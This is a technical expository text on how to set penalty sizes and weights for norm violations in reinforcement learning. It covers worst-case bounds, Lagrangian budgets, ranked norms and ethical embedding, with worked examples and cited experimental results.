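A designer who doesn't know the routes can still work from worst cases. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a predictable world in which ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses $C$ points at every later step. If a bad choice always leads to such a state within $H$ steps, the best policy avoids bad choices when

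$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the best unsafe future, with a reward of $r_{\max}$ on each of the $H$ steps before the violation, with the worst safe future, with a reward of $r_{\min}$ on every step forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ must exceed 0.23 when the violation comes after two steps and 1.87 when it comes after ten.

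This bound assumes that the violation ends the task, but the courier carries on and delivers its parcel. If the agent receives a single penalty and then continues to earn rewards, the same comparison gives $p > (r_{\max} - r_{\min})/((1-\gamma)\gamma^{H})$. For the courier, this is about 1,235 points, roughly forty times the true threshold, because the bound must hold even for a robot that could earn 100 points at every step.

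Chance raises the figure further. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. Their penalty has the size

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

Here $D$ is the largest average number of steps any policy could take to finish. $C$, which now stands for controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a predictable world and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1 and $D = 20$, the penalty is 22 points when $C = 1$ and 44 when $C = 0.5$.

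Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any larger penalty, the best policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their claim that any smaller penalty leaves the best policy unsafe can't hold everywhere, because the agent needs no penalty when the safest route also earns the most reward. Since $D$ and $C$ are hard to estimate from experience, their agent instead uses the range of its own value estimates and updates the penalty as it learns.

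For norms that an agent can break by degrees, the shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a penalty proportional to the violation can enforce a limit exactly at some finite size, but one proportional to the square of the violation generally does so only as its size goes to infinity. Suppose a van gains 2 points for every km/h above the speed limit. A penalty of 3 points per km/h removes the incentive to speed. With a penalty of $c$ times the square of the excess, the van scores highest at $1/c$ km/h above the limit, so it still has an incentive to speed however large $c$ is.

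### Why ranked norms need steeply rising penalties

Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat all unsafe endings as equally bad, though they acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. If norms are ranked, the penalty for violating a higher norm must outweigh both the task reward and the penalties for lower norms that an agent could avoid by violating the higher one.

Suppose there is no discounting, breaking rules can gain the agent at most 30 points on its task, and one violation of a higher norm can save it up to ten violations of each lower one. The lowest penalty must exceed 30. By breaking the middle norm, an agent could gain 30 points and escape ten of the lowest penalties, so the middle penalty must exceed $30 + 10 \times 30 = 330$. The top penalty must exceed $30 + 10 \times 30 + 10 \times 330 = 3{,}630$. In general,

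$$p_k > 30 + 10\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{k-1})$$

and each threshold is eleven times the one below it. A fourth norm needs more than 39,930 points and a seventh more than 53 million. Safety margins grow too. If the designer rounds the lowest penalty up from 30 to 100, the next two thresholds rise to 1,030 and 11,330.

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, build such a ladder by multiplying the penalty by a fixed factor at each level. In a predictable world, the factor is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid an undesirable region. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a factor of 50, the penalty is 5 for crossing a bad region, 250 for crossing one of the worst regions, and 12,500 for ending the episode in the worst way. When the agent is still learning, the right factor isn't known in advance, so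 Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating it, setting it by rule of thumb or making it very large. They note that levels can be added only until the computer can no longer represent the numbers.

Precision becomes a problem much earlier. Neural networks commonly store values as 32-bit numbers. Near 53 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 4 apart, so adding 1 point of task reward doesn't change the stored value. Even at the third level, a 1% error in a learned value of −3,630 is 36 points, which is more than the agent could gain in total on its task by breaking rules.

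### What an oversized penalty does

In theory, a designer could avoid this arithmetic for a single norm by choosing an enormous penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows more generally that, under any large enough penalty, the best controllers are safe and at least as good as any other safe controller. In the courier's predictable world, a penalty of a million would not harm the best policy, because a robot on the lawful route never incurs it.

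But suppose the lawful route carries a 1% risk of one accidental trespass at step 2. The lawful delivery is worth 34.9 points, and the risk reduces that by $0.0081p$ on average. If the penalty is above about 4,300, the robot does best to stay at home. The designer may want that for a grave wrong, but probably not for trespassing.

Large penalties can also slow learning, even when the policy that earns the most reward is the right one. Suppose an action's Q-table entry is correctly set at 10 and the learning rate is 0.5. A single accident with a penalty of 3,630 points lowers the entry to −1,810. The agent then needs eleven tries without an accident to bring the entry within 1 point of 10, and it makes those tries only when it explores at random, because the action's entry is now so low.

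Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering lava from 0 to 5 points on a small grid with a goal, a wall and one square of lava. A random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents with small penalties learned policies that often ended in the lava, while those with large penalties took longer to settle on a policy. The penalty that the agent estimated for itself gave a good balance between safety and learning speed, and it grew when the researchers made the world more random.

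### When the agent has to infer the norm

A penalty can stop an agent from working if the agent can't tell which actions will bring it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newcomers to a simulated community can learn unfamiliar norms from sanctions. The newcomer enters a small grid representing a café, a bank or another place, and has two errands there, such as taking a seat and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies to everyone there, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns, but nobody tells the newcomer what it is. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see.

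Most of the study concerns language models, but Li and colleagues also trained deep reinforcement learning agents from scratch, with a separate agent for each norm and two types of neural network. The agents earned 10 points per errand and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. Li and colleagues compared them with agents trained without the penalties, testing each condition on 150 new episodes in the familiar café. "Joint success" means finishing both errands without a violation.

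| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully connected | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

With the fully connected network, penalties left the agent almost unable to do its task, and joint success rose only from 10 to 12 episodes. Penalised agents of both types waited on about 55% of their steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait.

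The rewards make waiting sensible for an agent that can't predict violations. Ignoring discounting, two errands add 20 points and two violations subtract 40. A trip with two violations therefore loses about 20 points, while waiting for 100 steps loses only 10.

Li and colleagues removed the norm penalty and the collision penalty together, so their comparison can't show how much of the damage the norm penalty did. They also tried only one size of penalty. A smaller one might have let the agents keep completing their tasks, but probably wouldn't have taught them the norms. When Li and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the goal, task success rose to 39.0% and 54.7% with the two networks, but joint success barely changed with one and fell with the other. A language model reached 44.0% joint success when it had to infer the norm and 90.7% when they told it the norm.

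### Setting a budget instead of a penalty

The designer can also state how many violations are tolerable and let the training program adjust the penalty. The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit $d$ to the ordinary kind. For a norm, the cost can be 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ its average cost per episode, the problem is

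$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual way to solve it is to fold the limit into the objective with a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left[\, J_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right) \right]$$

For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the agent is maximising its task reward minus $\lambda$ points per violation. The multiplier is therefore a penalty size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violation. After each round of training, the program measures the average cost $\hat{J}_C$ and changes the price in proportion to the excess:

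$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the courier's designer tolerates one trespass in ten deliveries, so $d = 0.1$, and sets $\eta = 20$ and the starting penalty to 0. Suppose also that the courier learns the best policy for the current penalty before each update.

| Update | Penalty $\lambda$ | Courier's route | Violations per delivery | New penalty |
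|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 1 | $0 + 20(1 - 0.1) = 18$ |
| 2 | 18 | Shortcut | 1 | $18 + 20(1 - 0.1) = 36$ |
| 3 | 36 | Lawful | 0 | $36 + 20(0 - 0.1) = 34$ |

The program has reached a sufficient penalty, although nobody calculated the threshold of 29.9. If the delivery were worth 200 points, the same updates would raise the penalty above 59.7, and the designer would not have to change anything.

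The penalty continues to update, falling by 2 each round until it reaches 28. The courier then goes back to the shortcut, and the penalty jumps to 46. From then on, the courier trespasses in one round out of ten. This matches the budget exactly when averaged over training, but the designer has to stop training at some point, and the final policy trespasses either always or never.

Practical programs take smaller steps. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the SafePO software library, has a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Under the plain rule, an average cost of 50 would raise the multiplier to 0.876. The code then divides the combined training signal by $1 + \lambda$, which gives the task a weight of 0.53 and the cost a weight of 0.47. This division lets a rising multiplier shift the emphasis towards the norm without making the training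 signal ever larger.

Even so, the penalty tends to swing up and down. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that the plain update overshoots, so agents keep breaking the limit during training. They damp the swings by adding terms for how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast it is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a more elaborate controller, which reduced the swings further in simulation.

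### What the budget guarantees

In theory, the agent complies on average. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarise earlier proofs that the problem with a multiplier has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, and that the updates converge if the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. But an average of one violation per ten episodes could mean ten violations in one episode and none in the other ninety-nine. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, object to this averaging because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another.

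Trained agents don't always keep even their average cost within the limit. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight standard simulated tasks, in which robots must avoid hazards or keep below a speed limit. They tried 25 fixed multipliers on each task, then compared the best one with the plain update and with an update in the style of Stooke and colleagues. After 2,480 runs, no method was consistently best. In one task, where the cost limit was 25, all three methods exceeded it, with final average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. Individual runs also varied so much that a method could meet the limit on average while some of its agents broke it.

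The step size and starting multiplier still need tuning. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to another library, large values can reduce the agent's reward and small ones can allow violations.

### Fixed penalties or constraints?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement must be met, partly because penalty coefficients are hard to tune. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients brought it within one percentage point of that target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the Lagrangian update did. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient.

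They also give a problem that no fixed penalty can solve. The task is to minimise $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit such as 0.5. With that limit, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $x = \pi/2$ for any $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ for any $c$ above 1, which makes $\cos x$ larger than it needs to be. The courier's all-or-nothing response to its penalty is similar. The plain Lagrangian update also fails to settle on this problem, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp it to get the right answer.

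Their point about accountability probably matters most for norms. Lowering a penalty from 40 to 25 looks like routine tuning, even if the agent then breaks the law on every trip. Raising a budget from one violation in ten deliveries to two openly changes the policy, and anyone can count violations to check whether the agent stays within the budget.

There seems to be no published reply to Ramirez and colleagues, but they discuss several objections themselves. A penalty suits a preference that has no natural threshold. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. An agent that stays within its limit during training may exceed it in use, although a penalised agent may do the same.

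Some evidence also favours penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among hazards. Any collision ended the episode. When the robot was trained with a penalty it estimated itself, it collided far less often than robots trained by two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero, but it earned less reward.

Someone still has to choose the budget, and the choice can matter as much as the size of a penalty. In the task where all three methods overshot, Spoor and colleagues found that lowering the budget from 25 to 10 cut the return under the plain update from 22.8 to 6.6.

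If the budget for a norm is zero, the measured cost can never fall below it, so the penalty can rise but never come down. The courier's penalty would go from 0 to 20 to 40 and stay there. The merchant has to cross one dangerous square on every journey, so its penalty would grow without end. Ramirez and colleagues treat a multiplier that keeps growing as a sign that the agent can't satisfy the constraint. The merchant's designer could allow one violation per journey, but only after finding out from the map that one is unavoidable. With several norms, the designer needs a budget for each, and those budgets don't determine which norm the agent should break when it can't keep them all.

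## Can the weights be calculated instead of guessed?

Designers often know which norm matters more before they know how large each penalty should be. The merchant's designer may be sure that reaching the market before sunset takes priority over staying out of dangerous squares, but not know whether to set the penalties at 10 and 5 or at 1,000 and 50. For small environments with known rules, a program can calculate the penalties from the ranking. The calculation treats each norm as an objective and each penalty as a weight.

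### Penalties as weights

As explained earlier, a weighted sum of the task and the norms equals the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each violation. Neufeld and colleagues write this as $R' = \vec{w}\cdot\vec{R}$, where $\vec{w}$ holds the penalties and a 1 for the task. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the same equation holds for whole journeys, so every policy gets the same score either way:

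$$V^{\pi}_{\text{penalised}}(s) = \vec{w}\cdot\vec{V}^{\pi}(s)$$

The two approaches can also match during learning. Suppose the agent keeps a Q-table for each norm and one for the task, starts them all at zero and updates them with the same learning rate. The weighted sum of the tables will equal the single penalised table after every step, provided that all the updates assume the same next action, the one with the highest weighted sum. If each update instead used the action with the highest value in its own table, the task update would assume that the merchant cuts the next tree, while the norm update would assume that he spares it. The weighted sum would then include the value of getting the wood without the penalty for cutting the tree.

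With fixed weights, separate objectives can't make the best policy more compliant, but their tables are easier to read. An entry of −1.8 for one norm means an expected 1.8 violations of it, after discounting.

Separate values also allow an exact definition of full compliance. Neufeld and colleagues write $V_{-\varphi_i}$ for the value of the objective that belongs to norm $i$. They call a policy $\pi^*$ maximally compliant if, from every state, no other policy does better on any norm:

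$$V^{\pi^*}_{-\varphi_i}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{-\varphi_i}(s) \qquad \text{for every norm } i \text{ and every state } s$$

They prove that such a policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm. Because of the discounting, later violations count less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation on the first step counts as 1, while two violations on steps 10 and 11 together count as only 0.74. A maximally compliant agent may therefore put off a violation even if that means committing two later.

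A maximally compliant policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms at once. On the merchant's map, no such policy exists when the only way to reach the market before sunset crosses a dangerous square. In that case the designer has to rank the norms.

### Is there always a large enough weight?

With only one ethical objective, the designer needs a single weight. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar showed when a sufficient weight exists. Besides its ordinary task reward, their agent gets a negative ethical reward for violating norms and a positive one for good deeds. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on both ethical rewards. An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if no other ethical policy earns more on the task.

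They prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight $w_e$ for which every policy that maximizes the combined reward is ethical-optimal. They call finding this weight "ethical embedding".

To see why a finite weight is enough, compare an ethical-optimal policy $\pi^*$ with a less ethical rival $\rho$. Write $V_0$ for the value of the task and $V_e$ for the value of the ethical rewards. The rival loses when

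$$w_e > \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{\pi^*}}{V_e^{\pi^*} - V_e^{\rho}}$$

The fraction divides the task reward a rival policy gains by the ethical reward it loses. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state), so one of these fractions is the largest. With any weight above it, every rival scores lower overall than the ethical policy.

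The argument can fail when the agent has infinitely many options. The van in the earlier example gains 2 points for each km/h above the speed limit and receives a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. If it exceeds the limit by $x$ km/h, the fraction is $2x/x^2 = 2/x$, which grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero. So no finite weight stops the van from speeding slightly.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small game about civility. Two agents walk to their goals side by side, and garbage blocks the way of the one on the left. This agent earns 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every other step. The ethical reward is 10 points for pushing the garbage into a wastebasket and −10 for throwing it at the other agent. Only three policies are best for some weight:

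| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage out of the way regardless | 4.67 | −5.0 | below 0.52 |
| Never throw it at the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.70 |
| Always put it in a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.70 |

The last threshold is $(1.43 - 0.59)/(2.4 - 1.2) = 0.70$. The designer doesn't need to check the first policy against the third, because the second policy overtakes the first at a lower weight. With a weight of 0.71, a Q-learning agent settled on the wastebasket in fewer than 1,500 episodes, although the best policy was worth only 0.012 points more than the runner-up.

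The weight only rescales rewards that the designer chose by hand. If the designer had set the ethical rewards at 5 and −5, the threshold would have been 1.4, and putting the garbage in the basket would still have needed to earn more than 7 points.

### Finding the policies worth comparing

A designer usually can't list every policy. An environment with 25 states and 4 actions has $4^{25}$ deterministic policies, or about a million billion. But the answer can depend only on policies that are best for some choice of weights, which together are called the convex hull. Barrett and Narayanan, in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (2008), introduced an algorithm, now known as convex hull value iteration, that finds these policies.

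It extends value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a} \sum_{s'} Pr(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Convex hull value iteration keeps a set of value vectors for each state, with one entry per objective in each vector, instead of the single number that ordinary value iteration keeps. For every action, the algorithm takes the vectors of the next state, multiplies them by $\gamma$ and adds the reward vector of the step. If the next state is random, it combines one vector from each possible next state, weighted by probability. It then pools the vectors of all the actions, discards those that are not best for any weights, and repeats until the sets stop changing.

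Suppose a state offers four futures, each written as (norm score, task reward): (0, 5), (−1, 12), (−1, 6) and (−0.5, 8). The program drops (−1, 6) because it breaks the norm as often as (−1, 12) and earns less. It also drops (−0.5, 8), because (−1, 12) scores higher if the penalty is below 7 and (0, 5) scores higher if it is 7 or more.

The program can also skip weights that the designer would never use. Rodriguez-Soto et al. and Neufeld et al. fix the task's weight at 1 and consider only positive weights for the norms. They then need only a partial convex hull, which takes less computation than the full hull.

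Value iteration uses the transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the environment, or good estimates of one, even if the agent will later learn without it. Once the program has found the hull, it has already found the policy that the designer wants. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (2025), argue that calculating the weights is still useful because other people may train agents in the environment, with learning algorithms that its designer can't foresee. If the reward already contains the right weights, any algorithm that finds the best policy will find a compliant one. A designer who trains one agent for one known environment gains much less from the extra step.

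### From a ranking to weights

With several ranked norms, the program searches the hull for the policies that do best on the highest norm, keeps those that also do best on the second, and continues down the list. The task comes last and breaks any remaining ties. Suppose that two norms and a task leave four policies to compare:

| Policy | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 5 |
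| B | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 12 |
| D | 0 | −2 | 9 |

Norm 1 outranks norm 2. Policies A and D never break norm 1, and A breaks norm 2 less often than D, so the designer wants A. The weights $r_1$ and $r_2$ therefore have to give A a higher total than each of the others:

| Rival | A must score more | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| B | $-r_2 + 5 > -r_1 + 5$ | $r_1 > r_2$ |
| C | $-r_2 + 5 > -r_1 - r_2 + 12$ | $r_1 > 7$ |
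| D | $-r_2 + 5 > -2r_2 + 9$ | $r_2 > 4$ |

The smallest weights are just above 7 and 4. With 7.1 and 4.1, A scores 0.9, C and D score 0.8, and B scores −2.1.

For larger problems, a computer finds the weights by linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Neufeld and colleagues use this program, where $P$ is the partial convex hull and $\pi^*$ is the wanted policy:

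$$\text{minimise } r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad \text{subject to} \quad \vec{w}\cdot\vec{V}^{\pi^*}(s) \ge \vec{w}\cdot\vec{V}^{\pi}(s) + \epsilon \ \text{ for all other } \pi \in P, \qquad r_i > 0$$

The inequality has to hold in every state $s$. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents ties and provides a safety margin, which a designer who doesn't fully trust the model might want to make larger. With weights of 7.1 and 4.1, policy C would overtake A if C's task value turned out to be 13 instead of 12. With $\epsilon = 2$, the smallest weights in the example are 9 and 6, and A would still win.

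These weights are much lower than a worst-case rule would require. In the example, an agent can gain at most 7 points on its task by switching policies, and it can avoid at most two violations of norm 2. The ladder of penalties for ranked norms would therefore set the penalty for norm 2 above 7 and the penalty for norm 1 above $7 + 2 \times 7 = 21$. The linear program's weights can be lower because they only have to cover trade-offs that are possible in the environment.

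Suitable weights always exist when the environment is finite. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues prove this in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023) by adding one objective at a time. They combine the lower-ranked objectives into a single reward that respects their order, which leaves two objectives, the combined reward and the next norm up. The fraction for a single ethical weight then gives a sufficient weight for that norm.

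### Ordered normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues built this calculation into the restraining bolt. Their ordered normative restraining bolt keeps the violation specifications but replaces the penalties with a strict ranking. Before training, the program converts the ranking into weights. The agent then learns as it would with hand-picked penalties.

They call a policy a prioritised compliance policy if it is best on the highest-priority norm, then best on the second among the policies that remain, and so on. Unlike a maximally compliant policy, such a policy always exists, even when the norms conflict. They prove that every policy that is optimal under the calculated weights is a prioritised compliance policy. The proof applies to optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find one during training.

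They tested the method on the merchant. In the conflict case, the higher-ranked norm obliges the merchant to visit the market before sunset after leaving home, and the lower-ranked one prohibits entering dangerous squares. With only the prohibition, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out, because it had to cross a dangerous square to get anywhere useful. With both norms and the ranking, it crossed that square, avoided a second one where the route offered more resources, and reached the market before sunset.

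The program gave the higher norm a weight of 15.5 and the lower one a weight of 57.5. A lower norm can need the larger weight, as a change to the four-policy example shows. Suppose policy B, which never breaks norm 2, means staying at home and earning nothing, and policy D now earns 20 points. The designer still wants A. A beats D only if $r_2$ exceeds 15. A beats B if $r_1$ exceeds $r_2 - 5$, because A also earns 5 points more than B on the task. The smallest weights are now just above 10 for the higher norm and just above 15 for the lower. The merchant's task already rewards going to market, so the sunset norm needs only a small weight. The prohibition needs a larger one to outweigh the resources beyond the dangerous square.

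The contrary-to-duty case combines the prohibition on dangerous squares with the duty to unload if bandits attack there. Neufeld and colleagues forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, as they had in 2024. The order of the two norms makes no difference, because the merchant can follow the duty without breaking the prohibition any more often. The calculated weights were 2.9 for the prohibition and 67.7 for the duty, a little over half of the 5 and 120 they had found by trial and error for the same norms. The merchant again unloaded in the first dangerous square and avoided the second.

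So the same prohibition needed a weight of 57.5 in one case and 2.9 in the other, probably because a merchant that has to unload under attack already loses its cargo when it enters a dangerous square, whereas in the conflict case it can fight and keep everything. The two cases also differ in other ways, such as the forced movement, so the duty to unload may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the calculated weight reflects how strong the agent's incentive to break the norm is in that environment, and a reader who used it to rank norms by importance would get the order wrong.

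### A car with three ranked values

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to moral values instead of individual norms. They define a value system as a set of values with a strict ranking. They treat the agent's task as one more value, which they call achievement. In the 2023 version of the work, achievement may take any place in the ranking except the top. Their example is a simulated car, and they report that its ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

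The 2023 version gives figures for one ranking: safety, then comfort, then achievement. The car earns 14 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. It gets −10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and −10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy area. Pedestrians choose at random between two crossings and sometimes stop on the way. The hull contained 14 policies. The best one under the ranking reached the destination without hitting a pedestrian or a bump and scored 6 on achievement. A car optimized only for achievement scored 10, but it got −20 on safety and −7.5 on comfort.

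The program returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so safety, the top-ranked value, again has the smallest weight. After weighting, the car loses 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for hitting a bump.

That does no harm as long as the car follows its best policy, because it then hits neither. But the 2023 program checks its inequalities only for the states in which an episode can begin, and from those states the best policy never leads to a choice between a pedestrian and a bump. If something outside the model, such as a skid, forced that choice, and everything else were equal, the car would get more reward for hitting the pedestrian. Neufeld and colleagues' full program covers every state, but they also recommend using only starting states in practice to keep the program small, and they did so for the merchant. A designer worried about skids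 could add the states after a skid to the possible starting states.

The weights for the car may not be the smallest possible. The 2023 program minimises the total score of the wanted policy to keep the designer's rewards low. That policy scores 0 on comfort and safety, so its total is 6 whatever weights those values have, and minimising the total does not keep those weights small. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by minimising the sum of the weights. In their setting, a norm's value is at best 0, so the problem would otherwise arise whenever an agent can comply fully.

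### Why the cost grows so fast

Although the merchant's map is small enough to draw on half a page, the calculation for the conflict case, with two norms and one task, took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and needed up to 256 GB of memory.

Part of the reason is that norms enlarge the environment. If the environment has $|S|$ states and the automaton for norm $i$ has $n_i$ states, the program may have to handle up to $|S| \times n_1 \times \dots \times n_N$ states. In the worst case, the number of policies on the hull is the number of actions raised to the power of that product. With 4 actions and 25 states, the limit is about $10^{15}$ policies. Adding one three-state automaton raises it to $4^{75}$, or about $10^{45}$.

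Each norm also adds a dimension to the hull. With one norm and a task, a policy is a point on a plane, and few points can lie on the outer edge. With more dimensions, a policy can be the best in more directions, so the program discards fewer policies and takes longer to work out which ones to discard. In Neufeld and colleagues' worst-case estimate, the time grows with the number of policies raised to the power $N/2$, rounded down. Going from two norms to four would square that estimate.

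Real hulls are far smaller than these limits. The civility game had 3 policies on its hull, and the car had 14. Neufeld and colleagues calculated the weights for the contrary-to-duty case on a machine with 16 GB of memory and describe that computation as fairly trivial. The merchant had to keep moving towards the market, so it could reach fewer states and choose between fewer routes.

In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the cost in an artificial environment, a grid with as many dimensions as there are objectives. Each move along a dimension costs the agent something on the matching objective, and the agent can choose between several goals. They tried 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives, with ten runs of each. Half of the combinations took at most 10 seconds on average, and 13 took more than 10 hours. With 7 squares per dimension, the average time to compute the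 hull was:

| Objectives | States | Time for the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each new objective multiplies the number of states by 7, but the computation time grows faster, by factors of 8, then 14, then 25. Picking the right policy and solving the linear program took about a hundredth of a second in total, even with seven objectives. So if the designer changes the ranking, the new weights can be calculated from the existing hull almost instantly.

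Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use these times to estimate how long the calculation would take in other environments, assuming that one with as many objectives and fewer states would take no longer. The merchant environment gives reason to doubt this assumption. It took hours with three objectives, while every grid with three objectives finished within 10 seconds, including one with 729 states. The comparison is rough because the programs and machines differ, and the numbers of states probably do too. But an environment where an agent can trade off wood, ore, danger and time in many ways will have more policies on the hull than a grid of the same size where it only has to walk to a goal.

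### Many agents and deep learning

In an environment with several agents, the best policy for one usually depends on what the others do. Designers then aim for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended ethical embedding to this setting. Holding all the other agents' policies fixed leaves a problem with one agent, which the earlier method can solve. The paper therefore splits the calculation into one problem per agent, both to find the ethical equilibrium and to find the weight.

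The test was a game in which agents gather apples to survive. Some agents are better at gathering than others, and all can put apples in a donation box or take apples out. The ethical objective is beneficence, so an agent with enough apples should give the surplus away. The agents learned to use the box in a way that let them all survive.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each agent must see the whole environment and have a best policy that doesn't depend on what the others do. The learning algorithm must also provably find the best policy, which rules out deep reinforcement learning. These requirements limited the experiment to two agents on a 3-by-4 grid.

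Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, gave up the guarantee in order to use neural networks. They worked with five agents on a grid of 16 by 32 squares, where each agent could see only the area around it. Instead of computing a hull, they trained the agents once with an ethical weight of 10, which they judged large enough to make ethics come first, and once with a weight of 0. For each agent, they then calculated the weight at which the two results would be worth the same. One of the good gatherers had these values:

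| Training weight | Individual value | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −164.65 | 15.33 |
| 0 | −125.33 | −0.28 |

The totals are equal when $-164.65 + 15.33w = -125.33 - 0.28w$, which gives a weight of about 2.5. The other good gatherer needed only 2.1, and the poor gatherers were better off when everyone was ethical, so they needed no incentive. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues took the highest figure, raised it slightly to 2.6 and trained the agents again. All five agents survived in every simulation, compared with none when the weight was 0, and in 1,000 simulations no agent took apples it didn't need from the box.

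The calculation compares everybody giving with nobody giving. It doesn't test whether giving is a Nash equilibrium, which depends on whether one agent would gain by keeping its apples while the others continue to give. The evidence that 2.6 is enough comes from the final training run.

In the other 2025 paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replaced both steps. They found the policy they wanted without guessing a large weight, by adapting an algorithm from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The algorithm maximizes the first objective to within a set tolerance, then improves the second among the policies that remain. They then searched for the smallest sufficient weight between 0 and 10 by repeatedly halving the range. At each step they trained the agents with the middle weight and checked whether the sum of their ethical returns came within 4 points of the target.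 When two of the five agents were good gatherers, weights of 5 and 2.5 passed, while 1.25, 1.88, 2.19 and 2.34 failed, so they settled on 2.5. When four of the five were good gatherers, the search gave 1.72.

| | Two good gatherers | Four good gatherers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight found | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All agents survive, weight 0 | 10% | 66% |
| All agents survive, target policy | 100% | 99% |
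| All agents survive, weight found | 100% | 98% |

This version of the game has more than $10^{64}$ states, far too many for any method that computes a hull. Each of the six trial runs took about 70 million training steps. In the search, weights of 5 or more lowered the agents' individual returns and barely raised their ethical returns, so a designer might want a small weight.

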